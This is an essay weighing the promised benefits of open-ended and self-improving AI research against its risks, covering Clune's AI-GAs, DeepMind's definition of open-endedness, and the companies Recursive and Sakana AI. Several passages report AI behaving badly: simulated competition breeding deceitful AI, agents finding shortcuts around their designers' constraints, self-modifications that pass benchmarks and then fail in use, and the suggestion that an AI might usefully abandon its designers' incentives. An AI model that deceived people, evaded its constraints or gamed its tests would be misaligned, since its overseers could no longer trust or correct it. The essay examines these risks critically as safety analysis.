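# The promised benefits of open-ended and AI-generating algorithms, and how their advocates weigh them against the risks

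## What open-ended and AI-generating algorithms are, and what they are said to promise

An open-ended algorithm is a computer program that keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs, whereas an ordinary program stops once it has solved its problem. Open-endedness began as a topic in artificial life, a small field in which researchers build simulated worlds and watch what evolves. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, a term the computer scientist Jeff Clune introduced in 2019, is a program that learns by itself how to produce general artificial intelligence, roughly AI at least as smart as a human. The two ideas overlap because many people who hope to automate the creation of AI expect an open-ended process to do it.

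Clune and others in the field accept that research on open-ended and AI-generating algorithms carries dangers that ordinary AI research does not. They defend it on the grounds that it could lead to cures, faster science, an understanding of how intelligence arose, and safer AI. To judge that defence, one has to know what these algorithms are and which of the promised benefits depend on them.

### Evolution as the model

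The standard example of an open-ended process is life on Earth. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes it as a single run of a single algorithm. The run started with something like one simple cell, led over billions of years to photosynthesis, the flight of birds and the human mind, and is still going. Computer scientists have long copied parts of this process in evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that mutate a population of candidate solutions and let the better ones reproduce. Most of these programs run for a couple of days and then either converge on an answer or get stuck.

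Stanley and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fact that nature creates new problems along with new solutions. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and they created an opportunity for giraffes. A computer search usually has one problem, chosen by a researcher, and a limited space of solutions.

One partial remedy is novelty search, an algorithm by Stanley and Lehman that drops the goal. It keeps any candidate that behaves differently from earlier ones, whether or not it performs better. On a simulated two-legged robot, this produced better walkers, on average, than a search that rewarded walking. Novelty search is the simplest form of open-ended search. But it too runs out of interesting results, since there are only so many interesting ways to walk. According to Stanley and colleagues, researchers in 2017 lacked a good way to enlarge the space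 of problems during the search.

### A definition with two inequalities

"New" and "interesting" are vague, and the field argued for decades about how to measure them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, ties both words to an observer. Under its definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if and only if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

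The set-up is simple. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be aircraft designs, strategies for a board game or scientific papers. The observer watches until time $t$, forms a statistical model of what has appeared so far, and uses it to predict the artifact that will appear at some later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for its average over chance. The system is novel if

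$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one will come after it. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer gets a longer history to study. More study has to mean a better prediction.

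A noisy television shows why both novelty and learnability matter. If the set displays random static, an observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, and from then on no frame is harder to predict than any other. The set therefore fails the test of novelty, even though no two frames are alike. If somebody keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise, each switch is a surprise, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the set fails the test of learnability. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research lab that meets both conditions for a student reading its papers from elsewhere. The later papers would surprise a student who knew only the early ones, and reading the early ones makes the later ones easier to follow.

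Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs new but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept surprising human observers for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

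The definition does not require a system to produce anything useful, though the observer can choose to measure prediction error on useful features. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a system will explore every part of its domain. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself and that counts as open-ended for expert human players. Researchers later found strategies that beat re-creations of it and that amateurs can learn. A system can therefore satisfy both inequalities forever without finding a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Somebody has to steer it there, and Hughes and colleagues say that how to do so effectively without ending its open-endedness is an open problem.

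### AI-generating algorithms and the manual path

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, criticizes what he calls the manual path, which he argues most researchers in his field follow. They invent the components of intelligence by hand, such as attention, memory, planning and ways of exploring, and assume that somebody will later combine them into one thinking machine. He lists several dozen candidate components and says the list is far from complete. Combining them looks even harder, he argues, because a component that works well with some parts may fail with others, nobody knows how to debug a machine made of hundreds of opaque modules, and the job might need a team on the scale of the Apollo program.

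Clune proposes letting an algorithm learn the components instead. He thinks this could work partly because of what happened in computer vision. Researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 trained networks that learned everything, with better results. Clune expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself. He also argues that Darwinian evolution, a very unintelligent procedure, has already produced the human mind.

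An AI-GA rests on three pillars:

- Meta-learning architectures. A program searches for the layout of a neural network, a job that human designers otherwise do.
- Meta-learning the learning algorithms. An outer loop trains a learner across many tasks, so that it gets better at picking up a task it has never seen. Evolution did something similar when it shaped brains that learn within a lifetime.
- Generating effective learning environments. A program makes the training tasks, the rewards and the order in which the learner meets them.

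Clune thinks the last of these is the hardest and the least studied. In his group's early attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a simulated robot learns to cross an easy obstacle course. Once the robot can cross it, POET copies the course, alters it slightly, and tests the existing robots on the new version. POET discards the new course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, the best robot's controller starts training on the new course, while training on the old one continues. A robot stuck on one course can be replaced by one that learned a useful skill on another. POET could vary only hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could not have produced a door or a chess problem, however long it ran.

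An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended. It could have a target, such as passing the Turing Test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a human), and stop when it succeeded. A program that produced new kinds of music forever would also be open-ended without ever generating a general AI. Clune nonetheless expects open-ended AI-GAs to do better at very ambitious aims, because a distant target gives a search no guidance or bad guidance. He borrows Stanley and Lehman's example that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that scored best on an IQ test.

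### From starting at zero to starting with human knowledge

In 2019 Clune described an algorithm that would bootstrap itself from scratch, with intelligence growing from simple beginnings inside a simulated world. He didn't mean "from scratch" quite literally, since researchers would still choose some materials, such as the kind of neurons, and he suggested that a program generating environments might draw on the internet.

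By 2024 the plan had changed, because nearly everything a blind search can produce is junk and nobody had a formula for what people would find interesting. Foundation models, large models that developers train on broad human data and adapt to many tasks, offer a rough substitute for that formula. In an evolutionary loop, such a model can propose meaningful changes to a program or a text, where older algorithms made random ones, and assess whether the results are new and interesting enough to keep. Hughes and colleagues point to Voyager, in which a language model generates its own tasks in Minecraft and stores the skills it has verified for later use, and to FunSearch, which evolves programs that express new mathematical results.

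Open-ended algorithms and foundation models are supposed to benefit each other. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset fails the novelty test for the same reason television static does: an observer who has modelled the dataset has nothing further to discover. People may not notice, because they forget faster than they can exhaust the data. An open-ended loop would let the model go beyond what humans have written.

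The newest version of the idea is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. In May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence, a company Clune co-founded, announced its public launch with $650 million in funding (The Next Web, 2026). It plans to build a model that designs experiments, runs them and validates the results, beginning with its own code and supporting software (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

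This change has drawbacks that the advocates seldom mention. A system that starts from a foundation model builds on the products of human intelligence, which evolution did not have, so we can learn much less from it about how intelligence arises where there was none. The change also weakens the appeal to evolution as proof that the method works, because the method is no longer the same.

### What the advocates promise

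The promises have grown with the field. In 2017, Stanley and colleagues wrote mostly about creation and understanding. In *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019), Stanley placed open-endedness alongside AI among the great computational challenges and opportunities of the age, and in a keynote that year, *Open-endedness*, he spoke of "an entirely different level of automated creation". Seven years later, advocates talk about superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at a wide range of tasks. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune hopes it could cure all diseases, and Recursive calls the potential benefits "astronomical" on its home page.

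The table sorts these promises into three classes. A shared benefit would come from any route to advanced AI. A route-specific benefit would come only from the open-ended or AI-generating route. A by-product is a useful result that the research produces even if nobody ever reaches general AI.

| Who | When and where | Promise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues | 2017, O'Reilly website | Endless new designs for buildings, cars and medicines; new music, art and game worlds; surprising proofs; early warning of loopholes in laws | By-product |
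| Stanley and colleagues | 2017, O'Reilly website | Insight into how evolution and culture keep innovating | Route-specific |
| Stanley and colleagues | 2017, O'Reilly website | Good values that evolve in a world built to favour cooperation, with no need to define them mathematically | Route-specific |
| Stanley | 2019, *Artificial Life* | The creative power of natural evolution, running on a computer | Route-specific |
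| Clune | 2019, *AI-GAs* | Faster scientific discovery and change in every sector of the economy | Shared |
| Clune | 2019, *AI-GAs* | Knowledge of which conditions give rise to intelligence, on Earth and elsewhere | Route-specific |
| Clune | 2019, *AI-GAs* | A wide variety of minds and cultures to study and learn from | Route-specific |
| Clune | 2019, *AI-GAs* | Economically useful narrow AI, automatic design of networks and training tasks, new puzzles and virtual worlds | By-product |
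| Hughes and colleagues | 2024, International Conference on Machine Learning | Faster scientific and technological breakthroughs, and more knowledge in many fields | Shared |
| Hughes and colleagues | 2024, International Conference on Machine Learning | Greater human creativity through collaboration with AI | By-product |
| Clune | 2026, personal website | Cures for all diseases, abundance, relief for the environment, almost free education, space exploration | Shared |
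| Clune | 2026, personal website | Automatic discovery of other AI models' failures, which developers can then patch | By-product |
| Recursive | 2026, home page | A revolution in every scientific discipline | Shared |

Some entries could go in another category. A superintelligence could presumably design buildings however it was made, but Stanley and colleagues expect open-ended programs to do so without general AI. The manual path might also produce more than one kind of mind, but Clune claims that the limits of human imagination would keep the variety much smaller.

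The sorting matters because the biggest promises, the cures and the abundance, are all shared. A shared benefit is a reason to prefer the open-ended route only if that route is faster, safer or surer than the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conventional AI research would produce a cure for leukemia in 2045 and the open-ended route would produce one in 2040. The open-ended route would then deserve credit for five years of earlier cures, which is an enormous good for the people who would have died in those years but much less than the whole value of curing leukemia.

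Clune judged in 2019 that the AI-GA path was more likely to arrive first, though he said he was highly uncertain. He argued that simple methods that can use ever more computing power tend to win in the long run, and that small teams could start at once without waiting for a project on the scale of the Apollo program. But an AI-GA needs far more computation than was available then, and he expected the manual path to give society more useful systems in the near to middle term. Recursive calls its approach "the fastest path to superintelligence", without expressing Clune's uncertainty.

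Clune says that learning as much as possible is the only approach we know can work, because evolution produced intelligence that way. I give this argument limited weight because evolution had a planet and billions of years. Its success shows that such a process is possible, but leaves open whether anyone has the resources to run one.

The claim is weakest on safety, because Clune himself considers AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual path. Letting good values evolve in a gentle world could make AI safer, but Stanley and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Clune describes how a harshly competitive world could, by the same mechanism, produce AI that is violent and deceitful because those traits helped it survive.

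Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended, because doing what no human can do requires new knowledge that a fixed dataset will not supply. If they are right, every benefit that needs superintelligence also needs open-endedness, which would undermine this whole classification. But their claim is about the finished system, and it leaves much freedom in how to build one. Human technology is already open-ended by their definition, with people choosing the problems and checking the results. A laboratory that kept people in those roles might meet the definition just as well as a program left to improve itself.

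The comparison with other routes doesn't apply to the route-specific benefits or the by-products. However, the by-products, better design tools and better tests of other models, would arrive well before general AI, so they are a reason to do the early research but not to take the last and most dangerous step.

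## The case that the benefits outweigh the risks

The by-products might justify the early research, but Clune and the companies now building self-improving AI intend to build machines smarter than humans. Clune has defended that aim twice. He wrote *AI-GAs* in 2019, while working at Uber and the University of Wyoming, because he wanted more people to take up a neglected idea, and he emphasized what science would learn. By the time he wrote again in May 2026, he had co-founded a company to carry out the idea, and his argument had shifted to medical benefits, such as helping children with leukemia.

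### What science would gain

In 2019 Clune argued that AI-GAs would be worth building even if another route produced general AI first, mainly because researchers have only one case of intelligence arising to study. He quoted the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had the same complaint about evolution. Maynard Smith thought biologists would have to look at artificial evolving systems, because they knew of only one evolving system and couldn't wait for interstellar flight to bring them another.

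Researchers with a working AI-GA could run it many times under different conditions. They might learn which conditions are necessary for intelligence to emerge, which are sufficient, and which only speed it up. They might also learn how often general intelligence follows narrow intelligence. The answers would bear on our own origins and on the odds of intelligent life elsewhere.

Different runs would presumably produce different minds, some with cultures and histories of their own. Clune thinks a variety of minds could speed up science more than a single general AI would. Researchers would also want to study how each mind works, for the same reasons neuroscientists study animals.

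The scientific benefits are a good reason to build AI-GAs at some point, whichever route to general AI is fastest. But they are a weak reason to accept extra danger in order to build them now, because the same benefits would be available later. Clune says that if the manual path produced general AI first, people would still want AI-GAs for all the same reasons, and that a general AI from either path could speed up work on the other. A civilization that had already built general AI by a safer method could run these experiments afterwards, probably with better tools and precautions.

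### Four dangers

Clune focuses on what is specific to the AI-GA route. He leaves aside whether anyone should build general AI at all, which he thinks deserves its own article.

Clune ranked a sudden jump as the greatest danger. An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to ours. A laboratory might run such programs for years with little result, then add the last missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process with the same amount of computing power. The scientist responsible might find out only afterwards. Clune said that the science-fiction scenario of a researcher who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find that it has created sentient life is far more conceivable here than on the manual path. He thought this unlikely to happen any time soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he considered an unforeseen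 jump possible.

He contrasted this with ordinary AI research, where, he said, no amount of computing power spent on recognizing images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly produce sentience. That contrast is weaker now than it was in 2019, because the current versions of his idea start from language models, which generate text.

People who start an AI-GA also have less control over the resulting AI's values than people who build a machine piece by piece. A harshly competitive simulated world, for example, might breed violence and deceit. If ruthless competition were the faster method, or if people merely believed it was, some organizations would have a motive to use it despite the danger. Others might do so by accident, since programs routinely surprise researchers with the strategies they find for meeting a goal.

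Clune also expects an AI-GA to produce a very large black box, but he is unsure how much this matters. Existing neural networks are already very hard to understand, even though they are tiny compared with what general AI will probably require, so the additional opacity might make no practical difference. He thinks safety depends on how well people understand powerful AI at about the time they first build it, and that working it out many years later is of little use.

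The remaining danger is to the AI itself. Evolution produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of animal suffering, and a program modelled on evolution might repeat this in simulated creatures, if those creatures can feel. Clune thinks that some day they might. He thinks a simulation of a whole human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, would probably feel what the original feels. He asks whether researchers should ban algorithms that cause such suffering and how anyone should weigh it against the benefits of general AI, and he leaves both questions open. Even a failed project could cause this harm, since a program might produce vast numbers of creatures as sentient as mice and then get stuck, causing suffering without ever producing general AI or its benefits.

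Clune calls AI-GA research "more dangerous" than the manual path because a jump could go unnoticed, and the other concerns add to the danger. He wants people to invest in safety research specific to AI-GAs and every scientist in the field to take precautions.

### Why he advocated it anyway

Clune gives several reasons for publicizing a route to general AI that he considers more dangerous. He believes that technological advances do more good than harm, though he adds that this one is very different and could be an exception. He thinks society is better off knowing about the path and its risks, because people can then prepare. He also finds it hard to imagine society not taking the fastest path to AI, since he struggles to think of a powerful technology that humanity didn't invent soon after it became able to.

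The appeal to technology's record carries little weight because Clune concedes that this technology may be an exception. Vaccines and electric light did more good than harm, but nobody feared that switching on the first electric light might start an uncontrollable process. The average effect of past technologies doesn't establish whether this one is like them.

The case for openness is much better. If the idea is as powerful as Clune believes, keeping it among a few experts would leave everyone else unable to object, regulate or prepare. He reports that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish, that he discussed it with them at length, and that it wasn't easy. But openness only supports telling people about this research path, and Clune also wanted more people to follow it. One can warn the public about dangerous research without asking for money to expand it.

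### Two small probabilities

Clune asks for funding in his conclusion, noting that billions of dollars were going to the manual path and billions more to what he calls the mimic path, the attempt to rebuild animal brains in software as faithfully as possible, while AI-GAs received very little. He argues that even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1–5% chance of being the first route to general AI should want them to get a corresponding share of resources.

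Clune adds that this argument assumes the benefits of perhaps reaching general AI sooner outweigh the risks of reaching it through an AI-GA. He says that he "ultimately" accepts this assumption, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner or how much riskier the AI-GA route would be, or explain how he weighed the two.

Nearly everything depends on that condition. Suppose AI-GAs have a 2% chance of arriving first. The years saved come only in that 2% of cases, and so does the danger of an AI-GA running out of control. Raise the chance to 20% and both become ten times as likely. If winning by this route would do more harm than good, a higher chance of winning makes matters worse. The 1–5% can therefore tell a funder how much money the field deserves once somebody has shown that success would be a good thing, but it cannot show that success would be a good thing. (The scientific by-products are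 an exception, since they arrive whether or not AI-GAs win.)

Clune knows that many of his colleagues will find talk of dangerous AI and suffering programs fantastical, and he says that raising it is a risk to his career. He defends doing so by comparing the situation to an asteroid. If one big enough to end civilization had a 1% chance of striking within the next decade or century, he argues, it would be foolish not to start talking about ways to track and stop it.

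The two passages are in tension, because in one a 1% chance of success is enough to justify paying people to build the technology, while in the other the same chance of disaster justifies discussion and prevention. Someone who took the asteroid seriously would not fund a project that might bring it closer without first working out how much closer.

A more charitable reading fits the 2019 paper reasonably well. The 1% refers to the asteroid, not to the danger from AI-GAs. Clune used it to get sceptical readers to take an unlikely outcome seriously, just as he asks them to take an unlikely success seriously. He also called for safety research because he wanted effort to go into prevention too. The computing power that a successful AI-GA would need didn't exist, and a grant in 2019 would have paid for something like POET, with its simulated robots and tree stumps, which posed almost no danger.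 A funder could reasonably have paid for a few years of such work and then reassessed.

That defence gets weaker as the projects grow. It justifies inexpensive experiments by people still deciding whether to continue, but gives little support to a company whose declared purpose is to complete the work.

### The statement of May 2026

By 2026 such a company existed, and Clune had helped found it. He disclosed this in the second sentence of his new statement, and wrote that he had thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it. He told readers who fear self-improving AI, "I am one of you," and noted that he had co-written an article in *Science* urging humanity to make AI safety a priority and had advised governments and safety organizations.

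He gives three reasons for working on it:

- The potential benefits are tremendous, and he thinks they outweigh the risks.
- He believes it is inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI, so the best he can do is to help make it safe and beneficial.
- Open-ended methods can make AI development safer, for instance by searching automatically for other models' failures, as he and colleagues have done with a method called Rainbow Teaming.

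He first lists problems that he thinks superintelligence could alleviate and perhaps end. Every day, he writes, people say goodbye to children who are dying of leukemia or watch their parents decline with Alzheimer's. Many people lack healthy food, clean water or schooling, and humanity is driving other species to extinction because it doesn't know how to meet its own wants without wrecking ecosystems.

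This is the advocates' best argument for speed, far stronger than the one he made in 2019, and it deserves an answer from people who would rather wait. A child with leukemia can't wait decades for treatment the way researchers can wait to learn how intelligence arose. Anyone who wants to go slowly has to admit that people may die because of the delay, possibly very many, and that they will be identifiable people with families. If superintelligence would save them, and somebody is going to build it anyway, a careful scientist who refuses to take part has perhaps avoided personal responsibility without making anyone safer.

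The case needs several things to be true at once, however, and Clune supports them unevenly. He says that superintelligence *could* let us cure all diseases, that it *should* create tremendous abundance, and that it *will* deliver a virtually free personalized education to everyone. He doesn't explain why he is more certain of some of these than others, or how any of them would come about. Cures would also have to reach patients. Clune partly acknowledges this when he says that there will be massive disruption along the way and that we need to completely rethink how we allocate resources so that the least well-off benefit, but he doesn't say who would do the rethinking.

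Clune's verdict is also slightly ambiguous. He first says that the benefits outweigh the risks and later that they are "more likely to outweigh the risks", which is a different claim. A gamble with a 60% chance of a wonderful outcome and a 40% chance of catastrophe is more likely to turn out well, but almost nobody would take it on everyone's behalf. Clune probably means that the benefits are larger than the risks when both are weighted by their likelihood. That would be a proper comparison, but he doesn't show it.

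The new statement omits some of what he wrote in 2019. He no longer suggests that this technology might be an exception to the rule that technology does more good than harm. He doesn't mention the suffering of simulated creatures, or a jump that the technology's creators fail to notice. He does say that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise us, and he cites his earlier papers for the details. The statement also leaves out the scientific benefits that filled the earlier paper, apart from exploring the stars and inventing things we can't yet conceive of. A short personal statement can't include everything, but someone who read only this one would not learn that he once judged this route more dangerous than the alternative.

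Clune's case now relies more on inevitability. In 2019 he wrote that *if* the technology was inevitable, society should know about it and organize to reduce the risks. In 2026 he says he believes it is inevitable and concludes that he should help build it. Work at other companies gives this belief some support. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to sell its shares to the public. So at least one large developer has made some progress in a similar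 direction, though outsiders can't easily check how much. It is a separate question how much the prospect of someone else building the technology should affect the weighing of benefits against risks.

### What Recursive promises

Recursive promises more than Clune does and says less about risk. On its home page, it says that the benefits of safely creating self-improving AI "cannot be overstated" and that it is time to scale it up massively. Recursive also says that it will prioritize safety and must make sure the system helps humanity flourish, but it doesn't say what would count as safe enough or what would make it stop.

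The company's chief executive, Richard Socher, gives the fullest account of the benefits. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk at an engineering conference, Socher (2026) described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make almost all of humanity's future inventions. He argues that farming, the scientific method and the Industrial Revolution each let the world support more people and produce more. He concludes, following the investor Marc Andreessen, that technology is the lasting source of economic growth. He adds that more technology can solve any material problem, as the Green Revolution did for starvation and indoor heating did for cold. In his view, more science leads to more technology, which leads to more growth and then to more human flourishing.

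Socher says a shortage of people holds science back. He borrows the point from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who predicted in 1964 that science would split into so many specialties that each would have too few researchers. Nobody can put a million scientists onto every niche problem, so Socher proposes to automate them. His machine would draw on existing knowledge, measurements of the world, simulations of whatever people can't yet measure, and physical laboratories for experiments that nothing else can replace. A swarm of AI agents would work with all four, learning to do AI research first and then moving on to physics, biology, medicine, economics and other fields.

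Socher's co-founder Tim Rocktäschel uses Lem a little differently. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he fears an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for humans to take in. If that is the problem, a machine producing discoveries around the clock would make it worse for humans, though the machine itself could keep up. People would then have to rely on results they couldn't follow, which is close to the opacity Clune worried about in 2019.

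Socher's optimistic history also covers only tools that people controlled, none of which improved itself or had goals of its own. It supports the belief that useful inventions make life better, but it provides little evidence that handing the inventing over to AI would do the same. Socher is candid about how far his company has got. It has improved the training of small language models and some of the code that runs on graphics chips. He calls this an important milestone but says it isn't yet true recursive self-improvement, which would require a system that can identify its own shortcomings and update every part of itself.

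Recursive's investors make the most specific promises. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, says the company's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which it will then use to cure diseases, design batteries and achieve fusion power. GV co-led the funding round, which valued Recursive at $4.65 billion. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, AMD through its investment arm. In July 2026 Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its research on AWS, the Amazon business that sells cloud computing. In Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026), an AWS executive says that self-improving AI creates a compounding demand for computing power.

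Nearly everyone who describes these benefits stands to earn money if others believe in them. That doesn't make the claims false. Clune was arguing for AI-GAs years before Recursive existed, and it is normal for people to invest in a technology they believe in. The greater worry is that, if the evidence turned bad, Recursive would have great difficulty deciding that its self-improvement loop was too dangerous to run, because it is betting that the loop itself is the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use AI to help with their research, but as The Next Web noted at Recursive's launch, their businesses are built on selling models and access to them.

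### Sakana AI and self-improvement for everyone

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has a different benefit in mind: it wants to make self-improvement possible for everybody who lacks enormous computing power. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, which announces its laboratory for recursive self-improvement, the company complains that almost all the leading work takes place inside the world's two largest computing clusters. It cites its program ShinkaEvolve, which solved complex optimization problems after trying only 150 candidate solutions.

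The company plans four stages. First, it will build models designed from the start to act as agents. Second, it will use them to automate research from beginning to end. Third, the agents will write, test and verify the code of their underlying models, and so begin to upgrade themselves. Fourth, countries and institutions that could never afford a giant cluster will build the AI they need for their own problems, and self-improvement will become "a public good".

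This answers the question of who would get the benefits, which Recursive mostly passes over. A cure or a design tool is worth more to the world if a mid-sized country can develop it without permission from two or three American companies. But cheap self-improvement would spread the dangers too. If Clune is right that a laboratory could cross a threshold without noticing, it matters a great deal whether five laboratories are trying or five thousand. Governments can monitor a handful of enormous data centers but would struggle to monitor every university.

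Sakana AI is more candid than Recursive about what goes wrong. It says that in two years of building such systems, it has seen programs drift away from the conditions they were meant for, self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in use, and agents find shortcuts around their designers' constraints. It calls these failures the field's central engineering problem and promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to design verifiable safeguards from the start.

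It also claims that responsibility doesn't constrain capability, because responsibility makes capability sustainable. Clune's 2019 paper gives a reason to doubt this. He thought that some of the arrangements most likely to succeed might also produce the most dangerous values. If he was right, a developer will at some point have to choose between a safer system and a faster one.

Sakana AI has its own interests here. It says it sells an autonomous research assistant, and the announcement of the new laboratory is also a recruitment notice. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades and often speaks to the press about it, is the company's chief scientific advisor and is involved with the laboratory, according to Sakana AI's *Company info*.

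### What the reasoning leaves out

Clune told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, was less confident. He told Schlak that humans still choose which code the AI should improve and that AI is still poor at judging its own results. Others can at least dispute Clune's numbers, but he gives none for catastrophe in either of his two defences, and neither Recursive's home page nor Sakana AI's announcement contains one. None of these sources gives an estimate of the chance that superintelligence, once built, would cure the diseases.

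Clune calls the benefits "tremendous" and Recursive calls them "astronomical", but Clune also calls the risks tremendous. These descriptions are too vague to show whether the benefits are larger. A comparison would need a common unit, such as lives or years of healthy life, and a decision about whether the loss from human extinction includes only the people alive at the time or also everyone who would have lived later. That decision could change the result by many orders of magnitude. Without numerical estimates of the benefits and losses, nobody can work out the break-even risk, the added probability of catastrophe at which expected benefit and expected loss are equal.

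In 2019 Clune named the right comparison, between general AI reached by his route and general AI reached somewhat later by another. In 2026 he instead compares a world with superintelligence to today's suffering. But medicine will keep improving while people argue about self-improving AI. Doctors already cure many children with leukemia, and they will probably cure more of them in ten years whatever Recursive does.

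**Who bears the risk.** If Recursive succeeds, its founders and investors will become extremely rich, and the sick may gain even more. If it fails as companies ordinarily do, the investors will lose their money, but the kind of failure Clune has lost sleep over would harm everybody. Patients who are dying now might reasonably accept a lot of danger for the chance of a cure. Their healthy grandchildren have less to gain from haste and more years to lose. The simulated creatures that Clune worried about in 2019 would be harmed without receiving any of the cures.

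## The case for control first, or for another route to the same benefits

Most critics of open-ended AI research accept that cures and faster science would have some value. Some, who work in the field themselves, say the benefits count only if people can control the systems that produce them. Others think most of the benefits could come from AI that neither improves itself nor pursues its own goals, which would make the risk unnecessary.

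### Setting the incentives and hoping for the result

Clune has co-written arguments for control as well as for going ahead. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search to produce only safe results.

Their worry is that the designer of such a search specifies so little. A researcher who wants a program to recognize cats can reward it for recognizing cats. A researcher who wants a simulated world to produce intelligence has to choose some rule, such as survival and reproduction, and hope that it leads there. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can come apart:

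- The ideal objective is what the researcher wants, which normally includes nobody getting hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents end up pursuing, if they are able to learn.

In ordinary AI research, the explicit incentives nearly always translate the ideal objective directly, whereas in open-ended search they are a guess about which creative forces will eventually produce something good. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it happened to produce human intelligence. It also gave humans desires that once led to more children but now often don't. People use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

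Ecoffet and colleagues see a possible benefit in this last gap. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice, love and creativity, exists because humans stopped following evolution's incentives, so it might be desirable for an AI to stop following its own. Most safety researchers instead want an AI to keep the goals its designers gave it. An AI that stopped following its incentives could turn out kinder than its designers or much worse. Ecoffet and colleagues say the outcome may depend on whether there are objective moral truths that a rational agent would discover. Philosophers still dispute this, so it would be reckless to rely on it.

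Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the conflict between creativity and control with two societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency tells scientists what to work on and restricts what they may tell each other. The directed society would probably make little progress. The free society would make far more, but it would also give everyone better methods of building biological and nuclear weapons. They say it is unclear how to design a system of innovation that gets the most benefit for the least risk.

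Real research communities fall somewhere in between. Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefence researchers decide which experiments are responsible to run and how much to keep secret. But these compromises depend on researchers who broadly share the public's aims and can often foresee which results would be dangerous. An open-ended program might not share those aims or be able to predict the dangers.

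People have also tried to steer evolution, with mixed results. They bred wolves into dogs, and they bred foxes for tameness in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and people who released cane toads in Australia did severe ecological damage without solving the problem the toads were meant to solve. Even the successes offer limited reassurance, because the breeders knew what a tame fox was, chose which foxes reproduced, and were much cleverer than the foxes.

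Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that could show how much control is possible while the stakes are low. A researcher could run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, let the copies continue with different random numbers and measure how far they diverge. If the copies ended up in similar places, open-ended search would be more predictable than pessimists fear. In another experiment, a search would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is a good model of the real problem, because designers would want to identify catastrophic designs without testing them. Ecoffet and colleagues admit that they offer "few confident recommendations", and that it may be impossible to reconcile creativity with control.

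### Safety as a minimum specification

Hughes and colleagues count safety as part of what makes a system beneficial. They warn that an open-ended system might take dangerous actions or invent things that criminals can use. People might be unable to understand its creations or guide it, society might not adapt in time, and parts that are safe separately might interact badly. They treat solving these problems as "minimum specifications", and write that a powerful system that still has these problems isn't beneficial and that the field shouldn't be striving to build one.

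Their argument is strongest for people's understanding of what a system produces, which both safety and usefulness require. People who can't follow the system's output can't supervise it. They also stop learning from it, so the system is no longer open-ended for them under Hughes and colleagues' definition.

But a system can be easy to learn from and still be dangerous. A program that designed one new pathogen after another, each surprising to a virologist and each easier to understand after studying the earlier ones, would pass both the novelty and learnability tests. Safety therefore has to come mostly from the added specification. Hughes and colleagues describe research that might help to meet that specification, but no way of checking that a system has met it.

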